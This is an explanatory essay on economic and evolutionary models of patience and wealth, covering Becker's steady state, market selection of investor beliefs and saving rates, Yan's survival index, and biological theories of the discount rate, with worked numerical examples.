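Unlike the households in Becker's model, real households do not know their future wages. Suppose that a worker with a curvature of 2 earns 1 in a normal year and has a 5% chance of earning only 0.4 the next year, with no way to insure against it. If she has no savings, another pound is worth 6.25 times as much to her in the bad year as in a normal one, so a pound set aside is worth about 1.26 times as much on average as a pound spent now, before interest and discounting. At an interest rate of 3%, she will save something as long as her discount rate is below 30%. The proof fails here because it infers an owner's discount rate from constant consumption, and her consumption is not constant. The most patient households also want a cushion, which pushes the interest rate somewhat below their discount rate. But once the worker has put aside most of what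 she would lose in a bad year, her motive to save weakens quickly. Her savings do not keep growing with the economy's capital, so risk explains why impatient people own something better than it explains why they might own a lot.

People may also value wealth itself, for the security, status or influence it brings. *Time Preference And The Distributions Of Wealth And Income*, published in *Economic Inquiry*, adds this motive to the standard growth model and finds that it too prevents a single owner from ending up with all the capital. A household then counts the satisfaction of ownership as part of its return. If the interest rate is 3% and a household's discount rate is 5%, it will keep its fortune as long as owning another pound is worth two pence a year to it. This taste for ownership must weaken as the fortune grows, or the household would never stop accumulating. In this model, an impatient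 household with a strong taste for ownership can hold more than a patient one that cares only about consumption.

### Owners large enough to affect prices

Sorger also addressed an oddity in Becker's model, where the sole owner of capital treats the interest rate as given. He showed that when owners take into account their effect on that rate, less patient households may keep capital too.

An owner who adds a unit of capital earns r on it but lowers the return on everything else it has. If each additional unit lowers the interest rate by s, an owner with k units loses sk. Setting the remaining return equal to the discount rate gives

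r − sk = ρ, or k = (r − ρ)/s

Every household with a discount rate below r owns capital in proportion to the gap between the two. The most patient household owns the most, but it stops accumulating when it would lose more on its existing capital than it would gain by saving more.

Pichler and Sorger (2006), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, studied economies in which households also know that capital raises wages. With two households and 5% depreciation, they computed the steady state when each household bases its saving on what both currently own. The table gives their results for three pairs of discount rates.

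| Discount rates | Capital of the patient household | Capital of the impatient household | Patient household's share | Capital of the patient household if both take prices as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% and 8.7% | 5.62 | 4.08 | 58% | 10.41 |
| 6.4% and 9.9% | 7.16 | 2.58 | 74% | 12.09 |
| 5.3% and 11.1% | 8.69 | 1.14 | 88% | 14.21 |

In the last column, the impatient household owns nothing. Total capital is higher there because no household saves less to keep the return high. In the middle row, the interest rate is about 6.4% if households ignore their effect on it and about 8.1% if they take it into account.

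The impatient household still saves at 8.1%, even though it discounts at 9.9%, because it supplies half the labour in the economy and its saving raises its own wage. A family that is one of millions has no such incentive. Pichler and Sorger suggest that the households in such models can stand for whole countries, or for powerful ethnic or regional groups, and the argument is much stronger when read that way. With one giant owner among many small savers, the outcome is closer to the earlier ten-household example, in which the giant holds the interest rate just under the next household's discount rate. At that rate the next household's fortune hardly shrinks, but the household has no reason to add to it.

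Curvature affects capital holdings in these calculations, though not in Becker's steady state. When Pichler and Sorger raised one household's curvature, that household ended up with more capital and the other with less, but never by enough to reverse the order of their holdings.

### How much the patient keep

Someone who believes in selection for patience can accept most of this and still think the main point stands. In every case Pichler and Sorger computed, the more patient household owned more, even when the two discount factors were 0.9251 and 0.9249, although they could not prove that this always happens. In Carroll and Young's model, more patient households also hold more wealth, if they are otherwise alike. In Bouché and Pakhnin's economy, the less patient own capital only when there is room left above the discount rate of the most patient. If the most patient owners held three quarters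 of the capital, everyone else would see little difference from a world where they held it all.

The reply is strong where discount rates differ a lot and much weaker where they are close together. In Becker's economy, any difference in discount rates leads one household to own everything, but with those nearly equal discount factors, Pichler and Sorger's patient household owned 4.86 units and the other 4.83. Progressive taxes have a similar effect, since households with similar discount rates stop at similar incomes. Once any of these mechanisms is at work, the concentration of ownership depends mainly on how much households differ in patience, rather than on the fact that one of them is the most patient.

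A more patient household can also end up with less than a less patient one. Under the tax schedule above, a household with a discount rate of 3% and a salary of £180,000 stops saving when its income reaches £200,000. It then owns £400,000, less than half the wealth of the clerk who discounts at 4%. Alcalá and colleagues describe a model by Drugeon and Wigniolle in which people differ both in how they discount the future and in how strongly present consumption tempts them. In that model, the most patient person may end up consuming less than others. And if patience grows with wealth, as Fisher thought, a small inheritance at the right moment can matter more than any inborn difference in patience.

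## The view that patience is only one of the traits markets select

In most of the models so far, every owner knows all future wages and interest rates, so owners have nothing to disagree about. Real investors have to guess, and some guess better than others. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses whose behaviour happens to maximise profits gain resources, while the rest lose them. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the idea to the stock market, expecting investors who forecast well to accumulate wealth until their forecasts dominated prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this claim the market selection hypothesis and worked out when it holds. In this research, an agent "survives" if its share of total consumption does not shrink to zero.

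### Saving and betting

In Blume and Easley's 1992 paper, each investor follows a fixed rule for how much of its wealth to save and how to divide its savings among assets. The paper doesn't model investors' preferences. If everyone divides their savings in the same way, the investor with the highest saving rate ends up with all the wealth. But when the future is uncertain, the division matters too. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) explain why, using a market with two assets, each of which pays out in only one of two possible states of the world.

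Suppose each year is equally likely to be dry or wet. Two investors start with equal wealth. One knows the true odds, while the other believes that dry years have a 60% chance. Both spend the same fraction of their wealth every year and split the rest between dry-year and wet-year claims in proportion to the chances they assign to each. The price of a claim is then the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, so a claim to £1 in a dry year initially costs 55p, leaving interest aside. The mistaken investor's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 54.5% if the first year is dry and falls to 44.4% if it is wet. The losses slightly outweigh the gains, and after a century with fifty dry and fifty wet years, the mistaken investor's share is about 11%.

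A higher saving rate can make up for mistaken beliefs. If the mistaken investor keeps 98% of its wealth each year and the accurate one keeps 96%, they still have nearly equal shares after a century. If nobody's beliefs are right and everyone saves at the same rate, the investor whose beliefs are least wrong eventually owns everything, and prices stay wrong permanently.

Skill at betting matters even among investors who all know the odds. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Laboratories worked out how much a gambler should stake to make his money grow fastest in the long run. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it, Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of one's money on every toss. Over 100 tosses, 60 of them heads, this turns £100 into about £750. A gambler who stakes half his money each time has a higher expected gain per toss, 10% instead of 4%, but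 ends up with about £3 after the same tosses. Blume and Easley extended the rule, which Trammell and Patel also use, to markets where prices set the odds. An investor that saves at the highest rate in the market and divides its savings according to the true probabilities eventually owns everything. A rational investor with accurate beliefs and a curvature of 1 would divide its savings this way. Rational investors with other curvatures would not, and if saving rates are equal they can lose out to investors whose rules don't make sense for pursuing any goal.

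In 1991, Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued that reckless investors could survive as a group. Most would do badly, but a lucky few would do so well that the group's share of wealth would rise. Blume and Easley answer that this can happen only with infinitely many reckless investors. In a market with a finite number, each one's share eventually falls towards zero, and so does the total.

Evolutionary finance, a later branch of this research, treats investment strategies as the competitors. Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, studies which strategies survive when their combined demand sets asset prices in each period. In earlier models of this kind, every investor reinvested the same fraction of its wealth, so differences in patience could not affect the outcome.

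### Accurate beliefs

Real investors do not have to follow a fixed saving rule. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that when investors choose their own saving, and some of them have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive among the equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy with complete markets whose total output stays within fixed limits. In such an economy, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Each agent has an index

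log β − (average belief error)

An agent's belief error is the logarithm of the true probability of events minus the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns them, on average. For the investor who misjudges dry years, it is about 0.02 a year, equivalent to two percentage points on the discount rate. Every agent whose index is below the highest vanishes. A patient investor with mistaken beliefs can therefore drive out an accurate but less patient one, and prices then come to reflect the patient investor's mistaken beliefs. If several agents tie for the highest index, wealth can swing between them forever.

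Curvature does not appear in this index, which is surprising after Kelly's result. Suppose that the safe return is 1% a year, that the fastest-growing portfolio grows by 3% a year on average, and that two agents both have a discount rate of 3%. The agent with a curvature of 1 holds that portfolio, as Kelly's gambler does, and spends 3% of its wealth a year. The agent with a curvature of 4 puts only a quarter as much into risky assets, so its portfolio grows by about 1.9% a year, but it also spends only about 1.9% of its wealth a year. Its higher saving makes up for its slower portfolio growth, so neither agent's wealth grows or shrinks in the long run.

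Agents may also learn. Blume and Easley find that agents who update their beliefs correctly, and who considered the truth possible from the start, have an advantage over comparable agents who do not. If several agents all learn the truth, the one with the fewest unknown quantities to estimate learns fastest and outlasts the others, but this advantage builds up slowly. If curvature is 1, one extra quantity to estimate makes an agent's consumption relative to its rival's fall roughly in proportion to 1/√t over t years, while a higher discount rate reduces it by a constant percentage every year. Any difference in discount rates, however small, therefore eventually outweighs a difference in learning speed, so patience decides who survives if everyone learns the truth and the economy does not grow.

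### Yan's survival index

In a growing economy, curvature matters again. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combined it with patience and beliefs in a single survival index:

I = ρ + γg + ½δ²

Here g is the long-run growth rate of log output, and δ is the agent's error about that rate, in units of the economy's yearly volatility. Only the agent with the lowest index survives.

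The index follows from how agents spend in complete markets. An agent does best when the last pound it spends on each possible history of the economy brings the same expected value. So for every history that might have unfolded by year t,

(probability the agent gives the history) × e^(−ρt) × c^(−γ) = k × (price of consumption in that history)

where c is the agent's consumption if that history occurs and k is a constant that depends on how rich the agent is. Everyone faces the same price. Now divide both sides by the history's true probability and follow the economy through the years as they actually turn out. On the left, the agent's probability relative to the true one shrinks by ½δ² a year on average, because events keep surprising the agent more than they should. The discount factor shrinks by ρ a year, and the value of another unit of consumption shrinks by γ times the growth of consumption.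 The right-hand side shrinks at some average rate R, which is the same for all agents. Therefore

long-run growth of consumption = (R − ρ − ½δ²)/γ

This is the Ramsey rule with a penalty for the belief error added to the discount rate. R replaces the interest rate r. It is the average rate at which a fortune would grow if its owner held the fastest-growing portfolio and spent nothing, and it equals r when there is no uncertainty.

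Total consumption grows at g, so no agent's consumption can grow faster than g forever, and at least one agent's must grow that fast. An agent's consumption grows at g when R equals its index. R therefore settles at the lowest index in the economy, much as the interest rate in Becker's economy settles at the lowest discount rate. The consumption share of every agent with a higher index I shrinks by (I − R)/γ a year.

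| Discount rate ρ | Curvature γ | Belief error δ | Index if g = 2% | Index if g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 3% | 1 | 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 5% | 3% |

If output does not grow, an agent with a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 4 beats an agent with a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1. The result reverses when growth passes about 0.7% a year, so at 2% growth the more patient agent loses. An agent with high curvature gains little from extra consumption when it is richer, and in a growing economy it will be richer later, so it wants to consume more now. At 2% growth, R is 5% and the patient agent's consumption grows by 1% a year, which is slower than the economy. Once the economy is close to its long-run path, that agent's share of consumption falls over a century to about 37% of what it was. Blume and Easley point out that dislike of risk does not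 cause this, since the same thing would happen in an economy without uncertainty.

For the third agent in the table, a belief error of δ = 0.2 adds as much to the index as two percentage points of impatience, so this agent only ties with one whose discount rate is 3%. The error is small: if output has a yearly volatility of 3%, the agent believes that the economy grows by 2.6% a year when it actually grows by 2%. An economist would need about a century of data to reject that belief at the usual standard of two standard errors. The error has a large effect because complete markets let the agent bet heavily on the mistaken belief.

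But this belief error lowers an agent's relative consumption slowly. If two agents have the same discount rate and a curvature of 1, and only one makes the error, that agent's consumption relative to the other's will typically fall to about 14% of its initial value over a century, though there is about a one-in-six chance that it will have risen instead. Based on his own calibrations, Yan called the selection process "excessively slow". He also found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong dominate the market. Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that markets eliminate inaccurate forecasters if either total output or agents' curvature stays within limits, but they could not extend the result much beyond those cases.

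### When agents cannot bet on everything

In complete markets, an agent with accurate beliefs can bet against a mistaken one and collect its money. If the claims needed for such bets do not exist, the mistaken agent may keep its money, and its mistake may even help it. Blume and Easley give an example in which two investors buy an asset that doubles their money every period. One knows this, and the other believes the asset will triple it. Both have a discount factor of 0.35 and a curvature of ½. The mistaken investor saves 37.5% of its wealth each period and the accurate one saves 25%, so the ratio of the mistaken investor's wealth to the accurate one's grows by half each period. By the tenth period, the accurate investor has about 2.5% of their joint wealth.

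This result requires a curvature below 1. An agent with a curvature above 1 saves less when it expects a higher return, because it needs less saving to reach the same future consumption. If the curvature were 2, a more usual value, the mistaken optimist would save less than the accurate investor and lose to it, but a pessimist who underestimated the return would save more than either and beat them both. If the investors could also trade a claim that paid out only when the asset tripled, the optimist would spend money on claims that never paid, and its share of the capital would shrink toward zero.

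Incomplete markets can eliminate patient agents too. In an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, where the only assets are money and one risky asset, an investor with correct beliefs and a low discount rate vanishes. One example does not show how common such cases are, but Beker and Chattopadhyay also found that some agent regularly vanishes in economies of this kind and that beliefs do not determine which one. In the numerical results of Rieger's *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2018), where households can borrow only against collateral, agents with mistaken expectations also survive.

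### Separating risk from time

In Yan's index, γ measures both how much an agent dislikes risk and how reluctant it is to let its consumption vary over time. Researchers in finance often use recursive preferences instead, which separate risk aversion from the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily an agent postpones consumption when it expects a higher return. With ordinary preferences the elasticity is always 1/γ, so an agent that is cautious about risk must also be reluctant to postpone consumption. With recursive preferences, an agent can be cautious about risk and still be willing to postpone consumption.

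Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studies two agents with the same recursive preferences, including the same discount rate, but different beliefs about how fast the economy grows. He finds that agents with mistaken beliefs can survive, and even dominate, for broad ranges of plausible values. In a draft of the same paper, Borovička (2013) explains how. When an agent's share of wealth becomes very small, its rival's beliefs determine prices. The small agent thinks these prices are wrong, so it expects a high return from betting against them. If its elasticity is above 1, the high expected return makes it save more, and it can "outsave" its extinction. The rival may recover in the same way if its own share shrinks.

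QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on the paper, gives formulas for these effects. Suppose that output has a yearly volatility of 3% and that both agents have a risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of 1.5. One has accurate beliefs, and the other is an optimist with a belief error of 0.2. With ordinary preferences, the optimist's share of wealth would shrink to zero. With recursive preferences, when its share is tiny, its wealth grows 0.9 percentage points a year faster than the accurate agent's. Relative to its wealth, the optimist holds more than twice as much of the risky asset as the accurate agent does, which adds 0.6 points in extra return but reduces growth by 0.2 points through greater volatility. It also saves an additional 0.5% of its wealth a year because it expects high returns on its portfolio.

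When the accurate agent has only a tiny share of the wealth, the optimist's beliefs make the risky asset too expensive. The accurate agent's wealth then grows about 0.14 points a year faster than the optimist's, mainly because it holds less of that asset. Each agent recovers when it comes close to extinction, so both survive. If the optimist's error were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the accurate agent would not recover and the optimist would end up with everything. A pessimist with an error as large as the original optimist's would vanish. So Borovička's result does not mean that agents with mistaken beliefs survive in general.

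Patience still matters. In his model, both agents have the same discount rate, so the outcomes do not depend on it. The same formulas imply that the optimist would no longer recover if its discount rate were more than about 0.6 percentage points higher than the accurate agent's, and that the accurate agent would no longer recover if the optimist's rate were more than about 0.1 points lower than its own. Between these limits, the two coexist even if one is more patient. QuantEcon shows that such coexistence is possible only if risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution.

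### Patience and its substitutes

An agent's discount rate affects its wealth only through what the agent does with its money. Blume and Easley compare this to biology, where natural selection acts on the characteristics an organism displays and only indirectly on its genes. Markets likewise select for the growth of reinvested wealth, and a low discount rate is one cause of that growth. Other causes can include low curvature of the utility function in a growing economy, accurate beliefs and, in some markets, mistaken optimism.

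The fact that a fortune has outgrown others therefore does not show that its owner is unusually patient. This inference is weakest when the economy grows fast, because Yan's index multiplies curvature, but not the discount rate, by the growth rate. At 2% growth, an agent with a curvature of 1 can beat an equally accurate agent with a curvature of 1.5 only if its discount rate is less than one percentage point higher. At 10% growth, its discount rate can be almost five points higher.

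## The view that natural selection favours moderate impatience

A trait that makes an agent's reinvested wealth grow faster helps it in markets but can hurt it under natural selection, which favours organisms that leave the most descendants. Around 1990, economists and anthropologists began to work out what discount rate natural selection would have given human beings. In most of their models there is a best rate, often a few per cent a year, and people who are more or less patient than that leave fewer descendants. In Becker's economy, by contrast, the household with the lowest discount rate always ends up with the capital.

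### Trading children now for children later

A forager with a store of nuts can eat them now and have on average 0.10 more children this year, or keep them until next year, when food will be scarcer, and have on average 0.11 more children then. If a child born next year adds 95% as much to her eventual number of descendants as a child born this year, keeping the nuts is worth 0.1045 of a child born this year and is the better choice. A forager with a discount rate of 15% would eat them now and leave fewer descendants.

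Now suppose that keeping the nuts would bring only 0.103 more children next year. That is worth about 0.098 of a child this year, so eating them is better. A patient forager with a discount rate of 1% would still keep them, and this time would leave fewer descendants. A forager with a discount rate of about 5% chooses correctly in both cases.

The same reasoning applies to any benefit that affects survival or reproduction. The marginal rate of substitution in fitness is the amount of a good an organism must receive later to make up for losing one unit now, so that its long-run number of descendants stays the same. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, observes that a gene variant neither spreads nor disappears if it makes its carriers trade present for future goods at exactly this rate. If no new variant can spread, people's preferences must match this rate.

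Selection could have shaped people's impatience even if they never thought about their descendants. It could have given them a taste for food, shelter and status, and a degree of impatience about getting them, that led their ancestors to good choices on average. Their ancestors did not need banks to trade present benefits for future ones. Rogers points out that every animal that builds a nest or a burrow is putting off a benefit.

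### Population growth as the discount rate

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled people who live for one period and can save for the next generation. Only those whose preferences give them the highest fitness their resources allow survive, and the population grows to the largest size the environment can sustain. The survivors follow the golden rule of saving, which means they save the amount that gives all generations the highest consumption that can be sustained, as if they cared about each descendant's wellbeing as much as their own.

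The example economy used to illustrate Becker's proof shows why saving can go too far. A discount rate of 3% leads to 6.6 units of capital per worker, which allows each worker to consume 1.43 a year on average. Consumption peaks at 1.51, with 12.9 units per worker. With 20 units it falls to 1.46, because more output goes to replacing worn-out capital. If consumption determines how many children people can raise, a group that saves past the peak will raise fewer children than one that stops there.

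At the peak, the interest rate equals the rate of population growth, because each additional unit of capital per person earns just enough to equip the newcomers. The selected discount rate therefore tracks population growth. In *Natural selection and saving*, a summary of the paper, Collins (2013) reports that Hansson and Stuart used population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins objects that this range assumes preferences can evolve quickly enough to follow a few centuries of population growth. He also notes that Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

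The human population hardly grew over most of its history. If preferences reflect that longer period, Hansson and Stuart's model predicts a discount rate close to zero, which is extreme patience. The moderate impatience in later models comes from factors their model omits, mainly sexual reproduction and mortality within a lifetime.

### Half of a parent's genes

Rogers started from kin selection, the biological theory of when natural selection favours helping relatives. A gene variant that makes a mother help her daughter spreads only if the daughter carries it too, and the chance that she does is one half if the variant is rare. A benefit to a daughter therefore contributes half as much to the variant's spread as the same benefit to the mother.

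Suppose a mother gives up an amount C of some resource. She invests it, and her daughter receives an amount B after T years, when she is the age that her mother was. At the same age, the two have the same prospects of further children. If they are also equally rich, a unit of the resource does each of them the same amount of good. The population grows at a rate n in the meantime, so one more birth after T years is a smaller part of the whole by a factor of e^(−nT). The variant breaks even when

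C = ½ × B × e^(−nT), or B/C = 2e^(nT)

An investment at an interest rate r turns C into Ce^(rT). Setting the two ratios equal gives

r = (ln 2)/T + n

With no population growth, the investment must double in one generation to break even, because the daughter's gain counts for half as much as her mother's loss. Rogers used a generation of 28.9 years, from the population of Taiwan in 1906, and obtained an interest rate of 2.4% a year. At a return of 4%, the daughter would receive 3.2 times what her mother gave up, which counts as 1.6 times the sacrifice. Variants that favour saving would therefore spread, and the return would fall as capital accumulated. At 1%, she would receive 1.3 times what her mother gave up, which counts as only two thirds of the sacrifice, and those variants would die out.

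Leaving money to a grandchild instead of a child does not change the required yearly rate of return. A grandchild carries a quarter of the grandparent's genes, so the investment must quadruple, but it has two generations to do so.

When the mother herself receives the later benefit, the halving doesn't apply. In a stable population, her only reason to discount the future is that she will have fewer children ahead of her. Rogers estimated this effect from birth records of nineteenth-century Utah and a standard table of death rates. A woman of 20 should value a survival benefit that arrives when she is 40 at about 53% of the same benefit now. Most of the fall comes in the first ten years, when her discount rate is between 5% and 6% a year. For benefits more than 50 years away, people of every age should discount at about 2% a year.

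### Why the 2% does not follow

The 2% rate attracted economists because it was close to real interest rates and followed from only the length of a generation and the fact of sexual reproduction. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accepted his general approach but rejected the number for two reasons.

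Rogers measured a person's prospects of leaving descendants by reproductive value, which he took from the biologist Ronald Fisher. This measure counts expected future children, discounted for population growth, and gives all newborns the same value. But if mothers save for their children, and the amount depends on the mother's age, some children start life richer than others and will leave more descendants. Robson and Szentes built an example in which people live for up to three periods and have an income only at age two. Children born to mothers of that age receive a transfer that their siblings do not, so they are more likely to survive. Parents who valued children by Fisher's measure would save too little in this example, and a variant that made them save more would spread.

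The other reason is that Rogers's equation determines the interest rate only if mothers choose to save for a daughter to use when she reaches the age they are now, and stop when the costs and benefits balance. Mothers of different ages can make this kind of transfer, and no single interest rate balances the costs and benefits for all of them. A mother of 20 can save for her newborn daughter to use in 20 years, and a mother of 40 can save for her newborn daughter to use in 40 years. At an interest rate of 2.4%, the first investment grows to 1.6 times its initial size, which is less than the doubling required, and the second grows to 2.6 times.

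If a mother makes no transfer of this kind, the equation implies only that the return is too low for it to be worthwhile. Similarly, an impatient household without capital in Becker's proof implies only that the interest rate is no higher than its discount rate. In the example by Robson and Szentes, mothers do save for their children, but the children use the money when they are younger than their mothers were. The resulting interest rate depends on how much food improves survival at each of the two ages, and can take many values. The same is true if the return on saving falls as people save more. Relatedness of one half still affects the trade-off, but it doesn't imply a particular interest rate.

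Sexual reproduction may make people more patient rather than less. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, compared sexual and asexual versions of a species whose adults divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Sexual parents keep more for themselves because each child carries only half of their genes. They are therefore more likely to survive to later years, so the future is worth more to them, and under plausible conditions they are more patient than asexual parents.

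### Growth plus mortality

A simpler account ignores transfers to children and asks only when a parent should have them. Suppose that members of a species can have b₁ children at age one and b₂ at age two, and that a fraction S of the one-year-olds live to be two. All newborns survive to age one. If the population grows by a factor λ each year, there were λ times fewer parents a year ago, so the births must satisfy

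λ = b₁ + (S/λ) × b₂

A child at age two therefore adds S/λ as much to the growth of the line as a child at age one. If a mutation reduces b₁ by one child, it must raise b₂ by λ/S children to leave growth unchanged. Selection favours a discount factor of S/λ, which corresponds to a discount rate of

ln λ − ln S = population growth + mortality

Natural selection favours a discount rate roughly equal to the death rate plus the population growth rate. A parent who delays having a child may die first, and if the population grows in the meantime, the child will be a smaller share of it. With 98% yearly survival and no population growth, a child next year is worth 0.98 of a child this year, so the discount rate is about 2%. With growth of 1% a year, it is about 3%. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, prove this result for a species with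 any number of reproductive ages.

Other animals seem to fit the pattern. Robson and colleagues note that predators kill a smaller share of birds than of ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Birds also put more into maintaining their bodies and rearing their young, as more patient animals would.

Under the formula, a more dangerous world can leave people just as patient. In Robson and Samuelson's model, people of all ages, including infants, face the same death rate. If that rate rose from 2% to 4%, population growth would fall by about two percentage points, and the selected discount rate would stay the same. A parent who postponed a birth would face a higher risk of dying in the meantime, but a child born straight away would face the same higher risk.

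Human evidence is harder to fit to the formula. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, and that population growth over about two million years was close to zero. With these figures, the formula gives discount rates of 1% to 4%, but estimates of people's rates today run as high as 12% to 20%.

### Risks that strike everyone at once

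The derivation assumes that people die independently of one another, so a steady fraction of a large population dies each year. But droughts, epidemics and hard winters kill many people at once. Robson and Samuelson show that such shared risks slow population growth even if average survival stays the same.

Suppose that each newborn's chance of surviving to adulthood is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, and that each adult has 4/3 children and then dies. If the risk is individual, three quarters of newborns survive in every period, and since 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the population stays constant. If the risk is shared, the whole population grows by a third in a good period and shrinks by a third in a bad one. A thousand people become 1,333 after a good period, then 889 after a bad one. The long-run growth factor per period is the geometric mean, √(4/3 × 2/3) ≈ 0.94, so the population shrinks by about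 6% a period. After ten good and ten bad periods, in any order, about 308 people are left.

To find the selected discount rate, suppose a mutant could have a child one period later than everyone else. A child born now survives with some chance S and then has 4/3 children. A parent who waits must survive the same period, also with chance S, so she needs 4/3 children next period to make up for each one she gives up now, whatever S is. This gives a discount rate of about 29% a period, whether the risk is individual or shared.

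When the risk is individual, the selected discount rate equals growth plus mortality, because growth is zero and a survival rate of three quarters corresponds to a mortality rate of 29%. When the risk is shared, average survival is still three quarters, but growth is −6%, so the sum is 23%. The selected discount rate exceeds this sum by the growth lost to shared disasters. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, explains that people should discount as if the disaster will not strike, since a delay sets them back most in the periods when everyone else is multiplying.

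Robson and Samuelson connect this to a puzzle about hunter-gatherers. Groups that anthropologists have studied often grow by more than 2% a year, although long-run population growth must have been near zero. One explanation is that populations grew steadily for long periods and then crashed. Suppose that a population with 2% mortality grows by 2% a year, and that every 35 years a disaster kills half the people of every age. Including the disasters, mortality averages about 3.5% a year and long-run growth is zero, so the two add up to about 3.5%. The selected discount rate is instead 4%, the sum of growth and mortality in a normal year.

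Shared risk can explain why people discount the future more steeply than long-run averages suggest, but it probably can't explain most of the gap between those averages and modern estimates of 12% to 20%. When disasters strike all ages equally, the discount rate that selection favours equals growth plus mortality in the years without disasters. Human populations have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year, and even with 4% mortality added, the rate would be only 8%.

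Disasters that affect some ages more than others also change how discount rates vary with age. Robson and Samuelson find that the rates fall with age if shocks to different ages vary equally and are not perfectly correlated. If the shocks affect infants according to the age of their parents, the rates can rise with age. Neither pattern makes people change their plans as a reward approaches, because the discount rate depends on their age, not on how far away the reward is.

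### Patience at different ages

Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, measure trade-offs in energy, which an organism can use to grow, stay alive, have children or feed relatives. They focus on species, such as humans, that mostly finish growing before they reproduce.

Before maturity, an organism's discount rate depends on the return to energy spent on growth, not on mortality or population growth. More energy early in childhood makes a child bigger, and a bigger child can gather more energy, so the gains compound. This return, and with it the discount rate, is highest just after birth and falls as the child approaches its adult size. After maturity, the rate is the sum of mortality, population growth and the yearly rise in the energy needed to have a child. Mortality and the energy needed to have a child both increase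 in later life, so the discount rate eventually rises too. It is therefore U-shaped over a lifetime, and lowest around maturity or slightly later.

Rogers found nearly the opposite for the young. In his calculations, preteen children discount slowly and young adults discount fastest, because young adults are about to lose their most fertile years. Chu and colleagues get a different answer because children in their model turn food into growth, while benefits in Rogers's model affect only survival. Both models assume that selection has perfected human preferences, yet their results differ, so that assumption alone does not determine who should be impatient.

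*Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* (Lu, Lu and Lu, 2022) reports a U-shaped relationship between age and discounting among 242 Chinese participants. This only weakly supports Chu and colleagues over Rogers, because the sample is small and people of different ages also grew up in different times.

In the model by Chu and colleagues, a newborn discounts the future so heavily that it would benefit from borrowing against its adult income, but it cannot. Parents and other relatives partly make up for this by feeding children. Chu and colleagues argue that selection favours such transfers when the young have a discount rate above the rate of population growth, and that the transfers partly smooth out differences between ages.

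### Private and collective patience

Private capital, such as a family's savings, mainly benefits the family's own children, while public capital, such as a dam or a terraced hillside, benefits the children of a whole community. Robson and Szentes (2014) modelled both in *A biological theory of social discounting*, assuming that individual selection shapes how much people save privately and that group selection, or competition between groups, shapes how much they invest collectively. In equilibrium, private capital must earn at least two to three percentage points more than public capital, so people are more patient when they decide together than when they decide alone.

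The difference is about 2.3% to 2.8% a year, which is what the halving of genes from parent to child would produce over a generation of 25 to 30 years (ln 2 divided by the length of a generation). It depends on groups competing as units over many generations, and biologists disagree about how often that has happened.

*Individual and social discounting in a viscous population* reaches a similar conclusion for animals that live in separate patches and seldom move between them. An individual loses a benefit when it dies, but a benefit to the patch lasts until something destroys the patch. The gap between individual and social discount rates is therefore widest when patches far outlive individuals and few animals leave. If this reasoning carries over to humans, a community or an institution may be a more patient owner than any of its members.

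### Crops and long-term orientation

The models so far give one discount rate for the whole species, or one for each age. *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (Galor and Özak, 2016) looks for differences between regions. A farmer gives up seed and labour now for a harvest months later. If a sack of seed returns three sacks in one region and eight in another with the same growing season, waiting feeds many more children in the second region. Galor and Özak argue that patient farmers gained more where yields were high, and that patience then spread through selection, adaptation and learning.

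Galor and Özak found that people today have more long-term orientation, meaning they place more value on future rewards, in regions where conditions before industrialisation gave a higher return on agricultural investment. Comparing rich and poor farmland would not prove that higher returns led to patience, because patient people may have chosen to settle on good land. Galor and Özak therefore used the Columbian Exchange, which after 1492 brought maize and potatoes to the Old World and wheat to the New. These crops raised potential yields by different amounts in different places, depending on soil and climate, regardless of how patient the people there were.

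This is evidence that returns to waiting shape how patient a society becomes, but it does not show that genes carried the effect. Five centuries are only about 17 generations. For a gene to spread from 10% to 50% of a population in that time, its carriers would need about 14% more surviving children than other people in every generation. Habits of saving can spread much faster because parents can teach them. Long-term orientation is also a broad cultural trait, and countries that differ in it may not differ in their discount rates.

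### Capital against offspring

The evolutionary models and Ramsey's model reach different conclusions about who wins because the evolutionary models measure success by number of descendants and Ramsey's measures it by share of capital. Take the two owners who each started with £1 million at a fixed interest rate of 5%, one with a discount rate of 2% and the other with 4%. Suppose that the patient family has one heir in each generation, while the impatient family doubles in number every 25 years. After a century, the patient family is one person with about £20 million, and the impatient family is sixteen people with about £170,000 each. The patient family then has 88% of the capital but makes up only 6% of the population.

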